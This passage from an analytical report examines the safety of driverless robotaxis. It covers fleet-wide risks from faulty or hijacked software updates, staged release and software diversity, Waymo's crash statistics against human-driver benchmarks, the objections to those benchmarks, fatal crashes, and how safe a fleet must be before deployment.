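A faulty update can disable many machines within minutes. In July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A similar fault in a fleet of cars could cause collisions that injure people.

An attack is worse than an accidental fault because the attacker chooses the time and place. In 2015 the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep on a highway through its internet connection and cut its power, and Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles. An attacker who gained control of a robotaxi company's update system could reach the whole fleet, perhaps during the morning rush hour. Failure rates from ordinary driving don't measure this risk, because an attacker looks for the situation in which all the safeguards fail together.

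Cars can reject any update that lacks the company's digital signature, and the company can require several employees to approve each update. These measures keep out forged updates but not genuine ones that contain a mistake, so the car also needs a way to return to its previous software if the new version fails.

When a company discovers a dangerous fault, it needs an instruction that takes the whole fleet out of service quickly, but an attacker could use the same instruction to block a city. The instruction would be safer if it made each car finish its trip or park at the next suitable place. Cars with unsafe steering or brakes would still have to stop at once.

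### Staged release and diverse software

A company can limit the harm from a faulty update by installing it on a few cars first. Suppose 4,000 cars each drive 1,000 miles a week, and a new fault causes one incident per 100,000 miles. Updating every car at once would lead to about 40 incidents in the first week. Updating only 40 cars would lead to 0.4 on average, with a 67% chance of seeing none that week. Updating 400 cars would lead to 4 on average, with only about a 2% chance of seeing none.

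Staged release therefore works well for common faults but badly for rare ones. Waymo's August 2025 release took several weeks to reach most of the fleet, and the first known school-bus incident came only after that. A company would be more likely to catch a rare fault if it first ran new software where the situations it affects are most common, such as near schools at the start of the day. It could also test each release against every type of incident it has already recorded, although this might not have caught the school-bus fault, which was new.

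Releasing updates in stages also does not protect against a fault that every car already has. The cars in Wuhan may have run the same software without trouble for months before they lost their connection.

Running different software on different cars limits how many fail at once. Suppose the second fleet in the earlier example ran two independent versions, each on half the cars, and each version failed once a year. The average harm would be the same, but the fleet would have two days a year with about 180 stranded cars instead of one day with 365.

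Maintaining and testing two driving AIs is expensive for the company, and each gathers only half as much experience. The two versions may also share errors, as the separately written programs described in Section 5 did. A city can get some of this diversity more cheaply by licensing several robotaxi companies, as long as they don't all depend on the same mobile network or cloud provider.

Within one company, the safe stop is probably the most useful part to diversify. A small, separate program that can pull the car over using only its own sensors, without a cloud connection, costs far less than a second driving AI.

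## What the crash record shows about each design

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is enough to show whether the AI's own faults, such as passing school buses or driving into floodwater, cause more injuries than the human errors it removes. IIHS points out that no other company volunteers its driverless mileage, so Waymo's is the only driverless fleet whose crash rate outsiders can calculate.

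On its Safety Impact page, Waymo compares this record with an estimate for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. Waymo's cars had about 183 crashes that injured someone, 82% fewer than the estimate of about 1,024 for human drivers. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% less common. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with 58 for human drivers, or 95% fewer.

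The difference depends heavily on the type of crash:

| Crashes with an injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% fewer |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |

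Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, and usually the other vehicle runs into the Waymo. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) studied federal crash reports from all the companies that file them. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times another vehicle hit it from behind, compared with a one-to-one ratio for human drivers.

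The AI's braking may contribute to some of these crashes. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* describes a case in Phoenix where a Waymo braked for a cat, and several cars ran into the Waymo and each other.

### How Waymo estimates the human crash rate

Waymo starts with police records from the counties where it operates. It counts the passenger vehicles in crashes on surface streets, excluding freeways, and divides by the miles that passenger vehicles drove on those streets.

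Waymo then adjusts the human benchmark for where in each city its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in the centre of a city and two in the suburbs. If they drive 20% of their miles in the centre, their citywide rate is 2.8. The fair benchmark for a robotaxi that drives 80% of its miles in the centre is 5.2, the rate human drivers would have with the same mix of miles.

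NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo counts every 68 recorded injury crashes as 100. It makes no such adjustment for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments.

Both sides of the comparison include crashes regardless of who was at fault. If another car hits a Waymo at a red light, the crash counts against Waymo, just as it would against a human driver.

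The calculation also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles driven but one crashed vehicle per 100. A robotaxi company counts only its own cars and miles, so its rate corresponds to the second figure. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the lower number overstates its crash rate relative to human drivers by a factor of about 1.7.

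*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, applied the same method to Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles. It also found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. It found no type of crash in which Waymo was significantly worse than people.

### Objections to the comparison

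Waymo's researchers developed this method, and Quartz reports that critics want more independent evaluations. The best one so far is the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues, who read the crash reports themselves and built a separate human benchmark. They found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles, almost the same as Waymo's 82%.

The two studies' results differ much more for San Francisco. Waymo's page reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, while the IIHS figures work out to 76% fewer. For all crashes that a person would report to the police, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35% there.

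The human benchmarks explain much of the gap. IIHS puts human drivers at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo puts them at 6.71. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and did not add unreported crashes. Waymo's benchmark is probably closer to the streets its cars use, but the size of the difference shows how much the comparison depends on the adjustment. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco, based on its own count, would still be 47% lower than the IIHS human rate.

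Both studies rely on mileage that Waymo supplies. But an error in that mileage could explain the whole result only if Waymo had driven less than a fifth of the miles it reports.

Jang avoided the mileage problem by comparing the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, which fits Waymo's results at intersections. Jang used an AI model to classify the crashes from the companies' descriptions, which can be incomplete. At least 18% of the descriptions of crashes in which an airbag deployed did not mention the airbag.

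Empty cars are a more serious problem for the injury figures. A human-driven car always has at least one occupant who could be injured, but Teoh and colleagues found nobody aboard in 31 of 64 driverless Waymo crashes serious enough to report. In Jang's sample, 44% of crashes with an occupied driverless car injured someone, compared with 28% of all driverless crashes. If Waymo's injury count rose in the same proportion, from 183 to about 285, the reduction would be 72% instead of 82%. Waymo replies that the reduction in airbag deployments, which don't depend on who is aboard, is just as large.

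Waymo's cars are also newer than average, but their age explains little of the company's advantage. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Compared with people driving recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Because liability claims depend partly on who was to blame, the study also provides some evidence about fault, which the crash counts leave out.

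The human drivers in the benchmark drove in the same mild climate as Waymo's cars, although Waymo suspends service in some storms while people keep driving. Teoh and colleagues found that about 5% of the human crashes happened on wet roads. Excluding them all would lower the human crash rate by only about 5%, far too little to explain a 68% difference. The record contains almost no evidence about snow.

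Excluding freeways is fair to both sides, but it means the results apply only to surface streets. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records leave out vehicles that weren't touched. The results would not include the moped rider in Section 7 who fell in front of a Waymo, or a patient whose ambulance was delayed by a stopped robotaxi.

In June 2025, Waymo also removed from the page the comparison for all police-reported crashes, in which its advantage was smaller. Waymo said in its release notes (Waymo (2025)) that it wanted to focus on the most severe outcomes. The figures remain available to download.

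Serious crashes are rare enough for chance to affect the estimate. With 3 observed and 58 expected, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. The count may also be missing a crash. *Driver Charged with DUI in Tempe Collision Involving Waymo Self-Driving Cars* (Hoodline, 2026) reports that a driver charged with drunk driving hit two Waymos in Tempe, Arizona, on January 18, 2026, and that the crash left someone with life-threatening injuries. The count was already 3 in Waymo's release for the period to December 2025 and has not risen since, possibly because Waymo classifies a crash as serious only once it has the police report. A fourth crash would change the reduction from 95% to 93%.

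Even if we drop the adjustment for unreported crashes, raise Waymo's injury count as if every car had been occupied, and lower the human rate by a fifth to allow for newer cars, Waymo still has 49% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The true reduction is probably much larger, because people leave many crashes unreported.

### Deaths

At least two people have died in crashes involving a driverless Waymo. On January 19, 2025, an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco with another car behind it. According to Waymo, a speeding SUV then hit the vehicles from behind. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reports that the six-car pile-up killed one person and injured five.

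The second death was in Tempe on September 14, 2025. Waymo told NHTSA that its car was slowing to turn right into a car park and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcycle hit its rear left corner. The 18-year-old rider fell into the road. The driver of a Chevrolet Camaro then hit him and drove off, according to Tempe Police's *Timeline Shows 19-Year-Old at Tempe Tavern Before Fatal Hit-and-Run* (2025).

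The total may be higher by now. In July 2026, a car in Los Angeles hit and critically injured a woman pushing a cart, then swerved into a Waymo, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). Wong (2026), in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*, reports that a November crash involving two Waymos left one person with life-threatening injuries.

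Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, set out in 2016 how far a fleet has to drive before its deaths can be compared with those of human drivers. If a fleet's true death rate is r per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is:

e^(−r × n)

If a fleet's true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a death falls to 5% when r × n is about 3. A fleet with no deaths in n miles therefore has a rate below 3/n, with 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that its rate is no higher than the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 273 million miles without a death.

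Waymo has driven almost exactly that distance, but with two deaths, which raises the number in the formula from 3 to 6.3 and the required distance to about 570 million miles. Its observed rate of 0.74 deaths per 100 million miles is lower than the national rate, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The deaths in these two crashes should count toward the AI's rate, even though neither crash seems to have been its fault. The human rate also includes drivers who were hit while waiting at a red light, so removing blameless crashes only from the AI's rate would make the comparison meaningless.

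Data from Teoh and colleagues provide a better benchmark than the national rate, which includes freeways and country roads and counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes. On surface streets in four of Waymo's areas, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have had about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. The chance of having two or fewer would be about 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

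Waymo's cars are therefore probably in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers in the same cities, but the evidence is much weaker than for injuries. The calculation also does not adjust for differences between streets. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and slower roads have fewer deaths.

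### Tesla, Zoox and Baidu

A small fleet can't show much about deaths, but it could show a good deal about injuries. The table applies the same formula to Waymo's human benchmarks:

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
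| Death (national rate) | 0.011 | 273 million |

A company with a few million driverless miles could therefore make a useful case by publishing them. Tesla has run robotaxis with monitors aboard and now also runs Cybercabs with no human controls. Outsiders need the mileage for each to tell whether Tesla's cars crash more often without a monitor.

Zoox's record has the same gap. Teoh and colleagues judged that 10 of its crashes between 2021 and 2024 were serious enough to report to the police, compared with 89 for Waymo and 50 for Cruise. Zoox may have driven much less, so its lower count doesn't mean it is the safest of the three. Nearly all of its 10 crashes also happened with a driver aboard.

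Baidu claims that its robotaxis are about ten times safer than human drivers. To check this, outsiders would need to know what Baidu counts as a crash, how far its cars drove and which human drivers it compared them with. For example, a count of only the crashes caused by moving robotaxis would leave out those in the Wuhan stoppage, where human drivers ran into robotaxis that had stopped in traffic.

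*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile in San Francisco than Waymo's. Each fleet had driven only about a million miles or less, and the counts included trivial contacts. Still, both companies used the same basic design, with remote staff and nobody at the wheel, so another company using that design can't rely on Waymo's results and has to produce its own.

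### Comparing supervised and driverless cars

Comparing Tesla's figures for supervised driving with Waymo's for driverless operation cannot show which design is safer. The cars drive on different roads, the companies count different crashes, and Tesla's figures reflect the human driver's interventions as well as the software's driving.

The IIHS data contain a hint that trained supervisors help. Automated cars with a driver aboard as the only supervisor were the striking vehicle in 1 of 41 reportable crashes, compared with 11 of 64 for Waymo's driverless cars. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference, and we would expect one if supervisors stop the AI from hitting things but can do little to stop other drivers from hitting the car. However, the two groups include different companies and routes, and shares of crashes do not show which group crashed more often per mile.

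Chen and Shladover found that self-driving cars with safety drivers crashed about as often as human drivers in San Francisco. Companies use such cars to try out software that is not yet ready to drive alone, so this comparison isn't a fair test of supervision.

A fair comparison would use one AI in one city and randomly choose which trips had a supervisor. The company would record every crash the same way and publish the miles driven by each group. Suppose driverless cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's current rate, and supervision would halve that. Each group would need about 70 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At an average of 15 miles an hour, the supervisors would have to work 4.7 million hours.

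A smaller trial could compare minor collisions, which are much more common. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), 6.1 million miles were enough to detect moderate to large differences in them. The result would be less useful, because a supervisor might prevent many scrapes and few serious crashes, or the reverse. It would also apply only to professional supervisors, not to car owners who may be looking at their phones.

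### How safe is safe enough to deploy

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and David Groves, also of RAND, argued against waiting for driverless cars to become nearly perfect. They compared allowing the cars on the road at 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until the cars were 75% or 90% safer. Early deployment saved more lives in nearly all their scenarios. Waymo cites the study as a reason not to delay.

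To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose crashes would kill 36,000 people a year if humans did all the driving. An AI is 10% safer than human drivers in the first year and improves by 10 percentage points a year until it is 90% safer. Once companies launch it, it takes over another 5% of all driving each year.

In this example, launching the AI in the first year prevents 67,500 deaths over ten years, while waiting until it is 90% safer delays the launch to the ninth year and prevents about 4,900. With the early launch, the AI is barely safer at first and prevents only 180 deaths in the first year. Most of the benefit comes later, because by the time the AI is very good, it already does nearly half of all driving. The example assumes that the AI would improve just as quickly without being deployed, which favors waiting.

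Early crashes could reverse this result if they turned the public against the technology. If governments banned the cars after three years, early deployment would have prevented only 2,520 deaths, about half as many as waiting. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes, Uber's in 2018 and Cruise's in 2023, were enough to shut down those companies' programmes. So far the damage has been limited. Waymo kept operating after both crashes, and China imposed a suspension after the Wuhan stoppage but lifted it within months.

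A threshold of 10% also leaves very little margin, because robotaxis drive extra miles while empty between passengers. If an AI is 10% safer per mile but robotaxis drive 11% more miles than the cars they replace, the benefit disappears. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, so they could drive five miles for every one they replaced and still have fewer injury crashes in total.

Human-driven cars are improving too. Judging by the Swiss Re figures, people in recent models had roughly 15% to 20% fewer claims than the average driver. An AI that was only 10% safer than the average driver might therefore be more dangerous than an ordinary person in a new car with emergency braking.

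No one could confirm in advance that an AI had reached the RAND threshold, either. A fleet would need to drive about 54 billion miles, 200 times Waymo's total, to have an 80% chance of showing that it caused 10% fewer deaths than human drivers. Showing 10% fewer injury crashes would take about 160 million miles. A regulator that adopted the threshold would have to rely on injury data, simulation and the safety case, and accept that it might be wrong about deaths.

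The average can also hide a change in who gets hurt. A system could be 10% safer overall and still hit more pedestrians, who, unlike robotaxi passengers, did not choose to take the risk. Waymo's results do not show this problem, since its injury crashes with pedestrians were 93% below the benchmark.

The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin cites Waymo's reduction in serious crashes to argue for wider adoption on public health grounds, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*. The argument is strong for Waymo on the city streets where it already drives, because its cars are much safer than human drivers on injuries and each trip that a human drives instead carries a higher risk. The argument is much weaker for Waymo on freeways or in snow, and for companies that have not published their mileage, because nobody outside these companies knows whether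 their cars have reached even the 10% threshold.
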